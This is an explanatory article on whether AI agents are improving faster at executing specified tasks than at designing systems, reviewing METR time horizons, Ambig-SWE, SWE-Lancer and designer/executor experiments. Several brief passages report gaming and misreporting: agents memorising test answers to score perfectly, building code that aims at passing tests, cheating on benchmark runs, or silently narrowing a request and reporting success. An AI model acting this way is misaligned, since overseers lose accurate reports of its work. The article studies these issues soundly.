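# Is AI improving faster at executing tasks than at designing systems, and how could we tell?

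## What is the difference between executing a task and designing a system?

In software work, executing a task means doing something whose goal and general method someone has already chosen, and designing a system means choosing that goal and method. A programmer who writes a function from a description is executing, while one who learns that customers keep abandoning the checkout page and works out what to build in response is designing. The distinction is decades older than today's AI systems, but it matters more now that they finish long programming jobs with little help when given a precise description. Whether they are improving as fast at design is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because "design" covers more than one ability and people easily mistake other properties of a task for design.

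Brooks (1986) made the classic statement of this distinction in *No Silver Bullet*, arguing that what makes software difficult to build is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He reasoned that if turning decisions into code takes a share *f* of the total effort, eliminating that work multiplies output by 1/(1 − *f*). Output doubles if coding is half the work, and rises tenfold only if coding is nine tenths of it. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) apply this idea to AI. A company can run many copies of an AI worker at once, but it cannot copy the people who frame the problem, check the result and answer for the remaining risk. Wang and Liu offer this as a framework for others to test, not as a measured result.

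### Agents and how people measure them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. On its own, the model takes in text, produces text and stops, but as part of an agent it can open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition beyond that core. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic if, among other things, it pursues a complex goal without instructions on how to do so. When people call a system "more agentic", they therefore already partly mean that it does more of its own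 designing.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Many engineers call the same thing a harness, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the software that runs the loop. A scaffold can contain design decisions. Engineers at Anthropic built one in which a first agent broke a product description into a list of tasks and a second agent worked through the list, and later built one with a separate planner, generator and evaluator. Whoever chose these divisions of labour did some of the designing before any model started, so a test score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

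Most such scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes each task as having defined inputs and success criteria, which a grader applies. The grader may be a program, another model or a person.

Interpreting a score requires a human baseline, which is the result or time of people attempting the same task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures its baselines. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. These people start without prior knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee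 who knew the project would often need less time.

Such baselines let researchers state an agent's ability in hours. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Agents typically work several times faster than the human experts, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would usually finish a two-hour task in less than two hours. If the horizon grows exponentially, it doubles at a fixed interval, called its doubling time.

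### Execution, method design and goal setting

The specification is what the person setting a task states in advance about the goal, the method, the interfaces (the agreed ways parts of a program exchange data) and the test of success. The agent has to supply whatever the specification leaves out.

Execution is carrying out a task, given a goal and a general method. Method design is choosing the approach, structure or experiments, given a measurable goal but no method. Goal setting is turning a vague need into a definite problem with a criterion for success. An agent has system-design autonomy to the extent that it does method design and goal setting without a person making the decisions. Researchers also use the term "research taste" for skill in picking problems, choosing experiments and interpreting results, which draws on both method design and goal setting.

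Design includes setting goals, because the client often can't state them all beforehand. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, wrote that people expect a well-structured problem to have, among other things, a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. An architect designing a house has neither at the start. The client mentions a budget and a number of rooms, and the other requirements turn up during the work, some of them late and almost by accident. Pirolli (1992), in *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, also counts finding, refining and reformulating goals among the processes of design. Brooks thought it impossible for a client to specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

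"Autonomy" is also ambiguous, because it can mean what an agent is able to do or what people let it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word in the second sense, treating autonomy as a choice the developer can vary while the agent's capability stays the same. An agent that stops for approval at every step may therefore be better at designing systems than one that never stops.

An agent can also ask questions without losing its claim to autonomy. Wang and Liu distinguish facts and preferences from decisions. An agent that asks which customers complain most is gathering facts, as an architect would. If it asks which measure of success to adopt, it has handed the decision back. Wang and Liu would have an authorised person make any decision that changes what the software means, however able the agent is. That is a view about authority, and one can hold it while thinking that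 agents would decide well.

### One request at four levels of specification

Suppose an online shop wants a better search box on its website. It could give an agent the work in any of four forms. The figures are invented, and each row also includes the decisions in the rows above.

| What the person supplies | Decisions that pass to the agent |
|---|---|
| **A named function.** "Write `clean_query` in this file. It removes accents and extra spaces and replaces the synonyms on this list. These forty tests must pass." | How to write the body of the function; in what order to work; what to do with input that neither the description nor the tests cover |
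| **A feature and its method.** "Make search tolerate misspellings by comparing three-letter fragments of words. Leave the search page as it is." | Which files to change; how close a match has to be; whether exact matches come first; which tests to write |
| **A measured target.** "Here are 2,000 past searches with the right product for each. The right product is among the first three results in 62% of them. Get that to 80%." | What causes the failures; whether to correct spelling, search by meaning, re-rank by past purchases or do something else; how to divide the system into parts; what outside software to depend on; which experiments to run |
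| **The bare request.** "Make our site's search better." | Whose searches matter; what "better" means and how to measure it; how much speed, money or privacy to give up for it; whether search is the real trouble at all; when the work is finished |

The named function and the misspelling feature require execution, though the second leaves a little room for choice. The measured target requires method design. Only the bare request requires goal setting, and an agent that handled it well without a person choosing the measure or the approach would show system-design autonomy.

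Somebody at the shop has already done a good deal of work to set the 80% target. They chose which past searches to include, decided what the right product was for a customer who typed "red thing for garden", and settled on the first three results, although a customer on a large screen may look at ten. If the sample contains only searches that ended in a purchase, it omits everyone who gave up, and an agent could reach 80% without helping the people whose complaints started the project. Such goal setting leaves almost no trace in the code, which is one reason it is easy to overlook when counting what an agent has done.

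The size of a code change is a poor indicator of how many decisions it required. Wang and Liu describe an order system with two states, active and cancelled, that needs a third, expired, for orders whose payment never arrived. The code change is one new value and a few conditions. But someone has to decide what happens if payment arrives after an order expires and what an old version of the app should do with a state it doesn't recognize. They also have to work out whether it's possible to tell which past cancellations were really expiries.

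*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of when coding agents should ask for missing information, starts from the observation that real requests, like the bare one, often leave out what the agent needs. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents around their users, gives the programming example "optimize the code", where the agent should notice that the user hasn't specified which aspect to optimise. Omissions have wider effects when the agent has to build a whole project from nothing. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for that kind of work, a missing requirement can affect the architecture, public interfaces and testing, whereas in a small repair it would usually affect one local behaviour.

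The agent can also fail at the bare request in a way that looks like success. It can replace the request with a smaller one without saying so, such as adding spelling correction, then pass all the tests it wrote for that feature and report that search is now better. Even if it does this flawlessly, its tests can't show whether spelling was the problem with search, because it chose them after choosing the problem.

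### Length, difficulty and ease of checking

A task can be very long and leave almost nothing open about its goal. Long tasks are therefore limited evidence about design, though people often rely on them because weeks of work seem to require planning. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, the agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the output must match the original exactly, including on tests that the agent never sees. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an unaided human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks; the model took 14 hours and cost $251. Nobody had to decide what gotree should do, because the model only had to reproduce the original program's behavior. Choosing the measure for the shop's search, on the other hand, might take only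 an afternoon, yet all of that work is goal setting.

In ordinary work, longer tasks tend to involve more design, which is why people confuse length with design. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. In a real long project, someone has to work out what the pieces are. A METR researcher, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, guesses that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people with no view of the whole could carry it out might itself take two months. If an agent receives the project already divided, its time horizon on the pieces doesn't show whether it could have divided the project itself.

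Difficulty is also separate from the distinction between executing and designing. A mathematician can state a theorem in one line, and a proof checker can test any proposed proof mechanically, so the problem fully meets Simon's first condition. Yet the theorem may go unproved for a century. A person or machine trying to prove it doesn't have to set a goal, but may have to do a great deal of method design, because the statement doesn't indicate how to prove it. Simon thought that the ingenuity in a hard proof generally consists in bringing in ideas from outside the space in which the problem was posed. An impressive proof is therefore evidence about method design, but little evidence about whether its finder could have picked a theorem worth proving. Plenty of design is also easy. Most people can lay out a page for a school fair, even though the need is vague and they have to choose their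 own method.

Verifiability, meaning how quickly, easily and reliably one can check that a result is good, causes the most trouble for this distinction. It is separate from how open a task is, although open goals are often harder to check than precise tasks. "Make this program run twice as fast, by any means" leaves the whole method open, but timing the program checks the result in seconds. By contrast, a company might give an agent an exact written procedure for moving ten years of customer records to a new database. The agent has nothing to design, yet a subtle error in the copied records may not surface until an audit months later.

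A check can also be quick but unreliable. Anthropic advises people who write tests for agents to make sure that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes, and many tasks fall short of that. Even a check that everyone agrees on may miss something, and an agent can then engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that the test's makers did not intend or allow. In the shop, an agent could score 100% by storing the 2,000 sample searches with their right answers, without improving the search for the next customer.

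METR (2026) lists several of these properties separately when describing how its benchmarks differ from real work, including how well defined a task is, how messy it is, and how much prior knowledge of a project it needs. Separating them matters when comparing execution and design. If agents do well with the named function and badly with the bare request, the cause could be that the bare request leaves the goal open, or that nobody can quickly tell whether the outcome is good. These explanations lead to different expectations about which work agents will take over next, and we can distinguish them only with an experiment that changes one property while holding the other fixed.

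### A boundary of degree

No specification removes every choice. Even the forty tests for the named function don't cover input that the shop did not think of. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, a paper written when many engineers wanted a program's description finished before anyone began coding, gives a similar example. A programmer writing the search command of a text editor reuses an existing routine for matching patterns. The routine happens to accept wild cards, symbols that stand for any character, so wild cards become part of what the search command is supposed to do. The choice of how to build the command has changed its specification, and one could not say when the programmer stopped executing and began to design.

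Long tasks with fixed targets also mix execution and design. MirrorCode specifies the program's behaviour down to the last character, but the agent still has to devise the program's overall structure, as Import AI (2026) notes. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux kernel. Although the target was very definite, the tests left the agents with design choices to make. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner, who reviewed the code for Modular, criticised some of these choices, several of which seemed to him to aim at passing the tests where a human would have built something more general.

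Design contains a great deal of execution. Simon described the design problem as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. His architect breaks a house into a floor plan, a structure and a heating system, and the heating system then becomes a fairly ordinary calculation from known temperatures and materials. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which about fourteen departments each solved a fairly well-defined problem and then met to resolve the conflicts between their solutions.

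Simon concluded from such cases that there is "no real boundary" between the two sorts of problem, and no reason to think that machines would need some unknown kind of process to cross it. If he was right, an agent that keeps getting better at well-structured pieces, and has a good memory to draw the next piece from, should also get better at design. But his own account leaves room for doubt. He granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem. He also warned that an architect who works piece by piece can have trouble with coordination: solutions to separate parts interfere with each other, and requirements that the design met early on are later forgotten. The navy, in his reading, took more elaborate precautions against this. So an agent could solve every piece very well and still have trouble fitting them together.

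Because the boundary is vague, people can describe the same tasks as falling on either side of it. METR calls the tasks in its time-horizon suite self-contained and well specified. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay that doubts the suite has much to do with the most ambitious things an AI might attempt, calls them all precisely specified. Yet the METR researcher in Planned Obsolescence says that, compared with jobs like the compiler, they are "not highly precisely specified". Each description is fair given what its writer had in mind. A report that agents do well at "specified" work therefore means little unless we know which decisions the specification left to the agents.

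### What it would mean for execution to outpace design

The claim that AI executes better than it designs can be about level, meaning that today's agents succeed more often with requests like the named function than with requests like the measured target. It can also be about rate, meaning that execution is improving faster, or it can mean that the gap between the two is growing. People confuse these meanings, and evidence for one may not support another.

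Suppose that agents succeeded on 80 of 100 named functions and 10 of 100 measured targets last year, and on 90 and 30 this year. Execution is still far ahead, but method design gained twice as many points, so the gap shrank from 70 points to 60. Someone who saw only this year's figures might wrongly conclude that design was falling behind. If performance is measured in time horizons instead of percentages, the gap can appear to grow or shrink depending on whether one subtracts the two horizons or divides them.

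## How can an experiment tell the two abilities apart?

To measure how good AI is at design and at execution, or how fast each is improving, an experimenter has to separate the two, which a single score for a whole job can't do. An agent that fails to improve the shop's search gets the same score whether it chose a hopeless method or wrote faulty code for a good one. Researchers have four main ways to separate design from execution. They can compare tasks that need different amounts of design, remove detail from the instructions, ask a model only to choose between plans, or give the design and the execution to different agents.

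A single success rate can't show whether an agent is better at planning or at execution. Suppose a task succeeds only if the agent finds a workable plan and then carries it out correctly. The success rate is then the share of tasks for which the agent finds a workable plan, multiplied by the share of those plans it carries out correctly. One agent might find a workable plan for 90% of tasks and carry out a third of those plans. Another might find one for a third of tasks and carry out 90% of them. Both would succeed on 30% of tasks. If both were given perfect plans, the first agent's success rate would rise only to 33%, while the second's would rise to 90%. A time horizon has the same limitation, because researchers compute it from success rates on tasks of different lengths.

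The obvious way to tell the two abilities apart is to read what the agent did and decide where it went wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, did this for 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and 32 by its successor o1. It attributes 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's to poor planning or poor choice of tools. GPT-4 more often failed by repeating an action that had already failed (12 runs), and o1 by giving up too early (16 runs).

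o1's planning could have improved even though planning failures made up a larger share of its failures, because it solved more of the tasks and its remaining failures came from harder ones. Each run also received only one label, although an agent may give up early because its plan isn't working. Researchers can read transcripts to find out what kinds of mistakes agents make, but to learn how much each ability contributes, they have to compare results under different conditions.

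### Comparing tasks by their properties

The easiest comparison uses existing tasks. Researchers rate each task on properties such as how clearly its goal is stated, then check whether agents do worse on tasks with a given property than on other tasks of the same length.

Kwa and colleagues did this with two METR collections. They used 97 software tasks from HCAST that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and the seven machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench, which take eight hours each. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to be more common in real work than in benchmarks, such as a limited number of guesses, an environment that changes while the agent works, no provided way to check an answer, and instructions that only partly state the scoring rules. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent for each task, and the number present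 was the task's messiness score.

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The team estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

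On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier tasks. The team found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off. Messiness affected the success rate but did not visibly affect how fast it improved, which counts against the idea that agents were improving only at tidy work.

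The implications for design are less clear, because only a few of the 16 factors have much to do with it. When the scoring rules are partly unstated, the agent has to work out what counts as success, which is a small piece of goal setting. A novel situation may call for method design. But the lack of a way to check an answer concerns verifiability, and an opponent who exploits every mistake can make a task harder even when the goal and method are clear. The messiness score adds all 16 factors together, so two tasks with a score of four might have no factor in common. We therefore can't tell from the total how much of the 8-point penalty is due to design.

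Kwa and colleagues also note that they chose the factors partly because they thought current agents struggled with them. That probably exaggerates the messiness penalty for the models of the time and makes it a poor guide to models released much earlier or later. The messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks were messy, so separating the effect of messiness from that of length depends heavily on the statistical adjustment.

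A change that makes a task harder for people may not make it harder for agents, as a small experiment in the same paper suggests. One HCAST task is to find a fact in "the AR report", which is somewhere in nested folders. The researchers made a messier version by leaving the report's name out of the question, replacing the folder names with random numbers and giving the files meaningless names such as "final". People needed 53 minutes for this version, compared with 24 for the original, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original task, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. With only about a hundred runs, chance could explain part of the increase.

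In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) argued more specifically that agents are especially strong at software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't require many new ideas. Greenblatt expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026. These tasks share three properties: they are software tasks, they are easy to verify, and they need few new ideas, which is close to saying that they need little method design. If agents excel at tasks with all three properties, that alone doesn't show which property is responsible.

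Another researcher looked for an answer in METR's data. They gave GPT-5.4 access to the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools an agent would have, and had it grade the task on about 25 yes-or-no factors. These included whether an agent could easily check a good approximation of its score, whether the task needed novel ideas, whether it was purely software engineering, and combinations that represented Greenblatt's conditions. The researcher then took four models from late 2025 and early 2026 and calculated how much their average success on each task differed from what the task's length predicted. If Greenblatt was right, the models should have succeeded more often than predicted on tasks that met his conditions.

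In the analysis, the three factors that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Of the other factors, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

This is weak evidence against Greenblatt's claim, because the tasks vary little in the properties the claim is about. Nearly all of them are software, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. The measurements were also noisy. The researcher checked only some of GPT-5.4's grades, and agents that cheated scored zero even on tasks they might have solved honestly. The researcher still believed that agents are much better at some kinds of tasks than at others, but had become less confident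 that any short list of measurable properties would describe the pattern.

The properties may also be too crude. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader commented that tasks which are merely expensive to check will probably be automated much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" if it is hard to evaluate because its goal is unclear or its result is hard to check. It argues that existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks of either sort, and that long human software projects contain many.

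Ratings of how hard tasks are to check can also go out of date. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a task may look unverifiable today as much because of the limits of current models as because of the task itself. If models become reliable judges of a program's structure, for instance, some tasks that researchers once rated as hard to check will become easy to check. This is a particular problem when comparing rates of improvement over several years.

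A better set of tasks would include all four combinations of an open or given method and a quick or slow check. If agents did well on tasks with an open method and a quick check, like speeding up a program, but badly on tasks with a given method and a slow check, like moving the customer records, verifiability would better explain where they struggle. The opposite result would favour method design as the explanation.

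### Removing detail from the instructions

Any two tasks differ in ways that nobody has rated. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using the same task twice, with the same test of success, and removing some of the instructions the second time. Both versions then require equally difficult code.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, with tests that check whether a repair works. Human annotators had already removed reports too vague to act on. For each remaining report, the model GPT-4o wrote a summary that conveyed the general problem but left out the details an agent would need to solve it. Six models from 2024 and 2025 then attempted the repairs under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary and a chance to question a simulated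 user. GPT-4o also played the user, and was told to answer only from the full report and a list of the files that needed changing.

Every model solved the most problems with the full report, fewer with the summary and the chance to ask questions, and the fewest with the summary alone. Being able to ask questions raised the number of problems solved by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, the highest share of any model, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

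The models made these gains when the instructions required them to ask questions. When they could choose, they rarely asked. In a separate test, the researchers mixed full reports with summaries and told the agents to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries, but this fell to 18% when the instructions stressed that success depended on asking. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any instructions, although it solved the standard problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. So skill at repairing code did not guarantee that a model would notice when a request was incomplete.

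Noticing a gap is useful to a designer, but asking for the missing facts is not yet design. The simulated user already had the answer because somebody had decided how the software should behave before the experiment began, and the summary left out that decision. When an agent asked which function failed and on what input, it was collecting facts, as in Wang and Liu's distinction between facts and decisions. A designer also faces questions that nobody has answered yet. The owner of the online shop may never have considered whether search should list in-stock products first, so somebody has to weigh the alternatives before there is an answer.

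The tests can even penalise an agent for designing. If a summary says that a program handles dates badly, and the agent chooses a sensible behaviour that differs from the maintainers' choice, the agent will fail the hidden tests. Ambig-SWE therefore measures how well agents work out what other people decided, by asking, investigating or guessing, more than how well they make their own decisions.

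To measure method design, an experimenter would need to remove different details. In the shop, the experimenter would keep the 80% target but stop telling the agent to compare three-letter fragments of words. The agent's drop in score from a version that included a good method would show how much supplying the method had helped.

Some studies have separated kinds of detail. *Asking What Matters* limits the agent to one round of questions and measures how much different types of missing information affect its success. Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguished information about the error and the expected behaviour from information about which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of problems when it had asked which files to change and 38% when it hadn't. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% and 61%, perhaps because it was better at finding the files itself. But the models decided when to ask,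 so the two groups of problems may have differed in other ways.

This kind of experiment can also be undermined if the full report or the eventual repair was in the model's training data, because the model can still draw on details removed from the instructions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps with information from its training. In one case, which involved how a program interprets two-digit years, the model recited internet standards from memory, concluded that the program's cutoff of 70 was arbitrary, and wrote a correct repair without exploring much of the code. Its success might reflect good knowledge of the standards or earlier exposure to the problem.

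The second possibility has since become more worrying. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems have appeared in training data, and recommends switching to SWE-bench Pro. Contamination makes vague instructions look less harmful than they are, and so makes agents look better at coping without a specification. If newer models have seen more of the problems, this ability will also appear to improve faster than it does.

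The summaries in Ambig-SWE are biased in the other direction. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real reports that annotators had judged too vague, and found that the real ones usually contained more concrete details, such as error messages and code fragments. Replacing a full report with a GPT-4o summary therefore probably lowers an agent's performance more than replacing it with a typical careless user's report would.

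### Choosing between finished proposals

Another approach is to remove execution from the test. The experimenter shows a model several written plans for the same job and asks which is best. The model doesn't write any code, so it can't fail because of bad code.

The best-known example is SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid over a million dollars in total. In some tasks the model does the job, and tests check the result. In others it acts as the manager and chooses between technical proposals, and its answer is correct if it matches the original manager's choice. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents (2025)*, a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, passed 26.2% of the implementation tasks and 44.9% of the manager tasks. The Decoder reported that models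 differed less from one another on the manager tasks.

The survey takes these results to mean that models were better at evaluating proposals than at writing code. But the two percentages aren't comparable, because a model can get a manager task right by guessing. Of the 265 manager tasks used in *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 39 have two proposals, 61 have three, 36 have four, 57 have five and 72 have six or more. A random choice would therefore be correct at most 27% of the time, while random code would pass almost none of the implementation tests. The 45% score on manager tasks is better than chance, but guessing could account for much of it.

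Tan and colleagues also report later scores for GPT-5. It chose the right proposal in 44.2% of the manager tasks, or 47.2% if it could look at the code first, and it passed 48.5% of 198 implementation tasks. Compared with the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these look like strong evidence that execution was improving faster, because success at implementation had almost doubled while success at choosing had hardly changed.

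That comparison is weak evidence because it involves one model from each of two companies, and the implementation scores come from different sets of tasks and different scaffolds. More importantly, nobody knows how high a score on the manager tasks could reasonably go. Several of the proposals for a job may work, and the "correct" one is whichever the person in charge preferred. When Tan and colleagues read 339 discussions of this kind, they found that the main reason for choosing a proposal was low risk in 43% of cases, a more thorough fix in 29%, and ease of maintenance in 16%. In most of the remaining cases, the proposal fitted the product better or promised faster delivery. A model might therefore choose a sound plan and be marked wrong because the person in charge cared more about avoiding risk.

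Tan and colleagues trained a small model on maintainers' past choices, leaving out the benchmark's own tasks, and its score rose from 34.7% to 53.2%. The trained model scored 9 points higher than GPT-5 did without access to the code. The benchmark can't show whether the model gained better engineering judgement, a better sense of what these particular maintainers like, or both.

A perfect score on the manager tasks wouldn't show whether a model could design anything itself, because choosing a proposal is easier than writing one. One proposal always matches the solution that the project adopted. Each proposal comes with an explanation of what is causing the problem, so someone has already diagnosed it. The model can also find relevant considerations by comparing the proposals. If one includes a warning that another would break an older version of the app, the model doesn't have to think of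 that risk itself.

Choosing also gets harder as the list gets longer. The small model that Tan and colleagues trained was right 74% of the time with two proposals, but only 39% with six or more. Someone writing a proposal has no list, so they have to come up with good options as well as recognise them. Choosing well is therefore only limited evidence that a model is good at method design, though choosing badly does suggest that it is weak.

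### Giving design and execution to different agents

The remaining approach tests how well a model designs without letting its coding affect the result. A designer agent writes a plan, and an executor agent carries it out. The experimenter pairs several designers with the same executor, so any difference in the results must come from the plans or from chance.

The choice of executor matters a lot. Suppose an experimenter tests a weak and a strong designer with a weak and a strong executor, and gets the following invented scores out of 100:

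| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak designer** | 20 | 50 |
| **Strong designer** | 30 | 80 |

Better design adds 10 points with the weak executor and 30 points with the strong one. The strong designer's plans are much better, but the weak executor carries out most of them badly, so an experimenter who used only that executor might conclude that the two designers were nearly equal.

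It also makes the difference hard to detect. If each score is the number of successes on 100 separate tasks, repeating the experiment with new tasks would typically change the gap between two scores by about 6 points. Luck could easily produce a gap of 10 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 30.

The strong designer's advantage barely changes with the executor if one divides the scores instead of subtracting them. The strong designer scores 1.5 times as high as the weak one with the weak executor, and 1.6 times as high with the strong executor. This is what the simple model at the beginning would predict. If success requires both a workable plan and correct execution, doubling the number of workable plans doubles the number of successes, whoever carries them out. So whether the value of design depends on the executor is partly a matter of whether one reports differences or ratios,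 much as with the gap between two time horizons.

The table also shows why it can be impossible to divide the credit for progress. If last year's agent was weak at both jobs and scored 20, and this year's is strong at both and scores 80, the share of the 60-point gain due to better design depends on which ability we upgrade first. If we upgrade the designer first, the score goes from 20 to 30, then to 80 with the better executor, so design gets 10 points and execution gets 50. If we upgrade the executor first, the score goes from 20 to 50, then to 80 with the better designer, so each gets 30. Neither order is more correct. Someone who tests only whole agents sees only the 20 and the 80, so they can't discover this problem.

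The rates of improvement in design and execution are easier to compare if an experiment varies one ability at a time. To measure the trend in design, an experimenter could have several generations of models write plans and give them all to one strong model to execute. To measure the trend in execution, the experimenter could give one set of good plans to several generations of models. Each trend would still depend on which executor or set of plans was held fixed.

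The main experiment to split the roles is TasteVal, a test of research taste, but Tan and colleagues ran a smaller one on SWE-Lancer's implementation tasks. Three models each wrote proposals for every task. A manager model combined the proposals into a revised plan, which Gemini 3 Flash then carried out. Only the manager varied. Gemini 3 Flash solved 49.0% of the 198 tasks when the manager was an untrained small model, and 55.6% when the manager was either GPT-5 or the same small model trained on maintainers' choices. Better plans therefore led to better results with the same model doing the coding, though the difference was only 13 tasks.

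They also compared the full system with Gemini 3 Flash working alone, which solved 48.5%. This comparison is less controlled, because the full system had three models investigate each problem before any repair began. It solved nine tasks that none of the three solved alone, but one of them might have solved some of those on another attempt.

When the trained manager had to hand over its chosen proposal without revising it, the success rate dropped to 46.5%, slightly below what Gemini 3 Flash achieved with no proposal. This supports the distinction between choosing a proposal and writing one. The SWE-Lancer manager tasks always included a correct option, but here models had written all the options and every one might be flawed, so skill at choosing didn't help much when none of them was good.

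Even the full version of this experiment tests only part of design. The manager started from other models' proposals rather than from scratch, and the original problem report and its tests had already set the goal. The experiment therefore tests a form of method design but not goal setting. Any experiment that scores plans against a preset target also leaves out goal setting.

Splitting the roles can also mislead even when the executor is capable. A very strong executor may replace a bad plan with a better one without reporting the change, so the results overstate the designer's ability. Or the designer may write a plan so detailed that it is effectively the program, and then the experiment measures the designer's execution too. An experimenter can limit the length of the plans or check whether the executor followed them, but still has to decide where design stops, and there is no exact boundary,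 as the text editor example showed.

The separation also prevents designers from learning by building. They often discover that a method is wrong only when they see it fail. A model that is good at changing course would get no credit for that ability if it had to hand over a single plan. Letting the executor report back would make the test more realistic, but a better executor would send better reports, so the designer's score would again depend partly on the executor's skill.

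## How fast are models improving at well-specified tasks?

Execution is easier to track over time than design. When a task's goal is fixed in advance, researchers can time people on it, score each attempt with a program, and give the same task to every new generation of models. METR has done this for models going back to 2019. The time horizon it measures doubled about every seven months up to early 2025, and newer estimates of the doubling time are three to four months. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, and with a 3.6-month doubling time it grows tenfold.

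### From task times to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks and the time each one takes a person. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks in March 2025. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. They included 66 of these because models from before 2023 could do little else. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, with only examples to infer the rules from, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30. Many of the professionals METR hired failed at the longer tasks. Of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and METR used only those to calculate the human times.

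Each agent then attempts every task about eight times in the original study and six times in METR's current procedure. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. When a task produces a numerical score, the researchers set a pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them.

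The next step is to fit a curve to the results. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues assume that the probability of success, *p*, depends on the logarithm of the human time, *t*:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the logarithms are natural. The researchers find the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half for any β, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h*/4^(1/β).

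GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If GPT-5's 80% horizon was five times shorter, β is about 0.86. On that curve, GPT-5 has an 80% chance of completing a 27-minute task, a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and a 12% chance at ten times that horizon.

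These percentages are averages over many tasks, and an agent's chances on a particular task can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So how hard a task is for a model depends heavily on things other than how long it takes people.

### The trend since 2019

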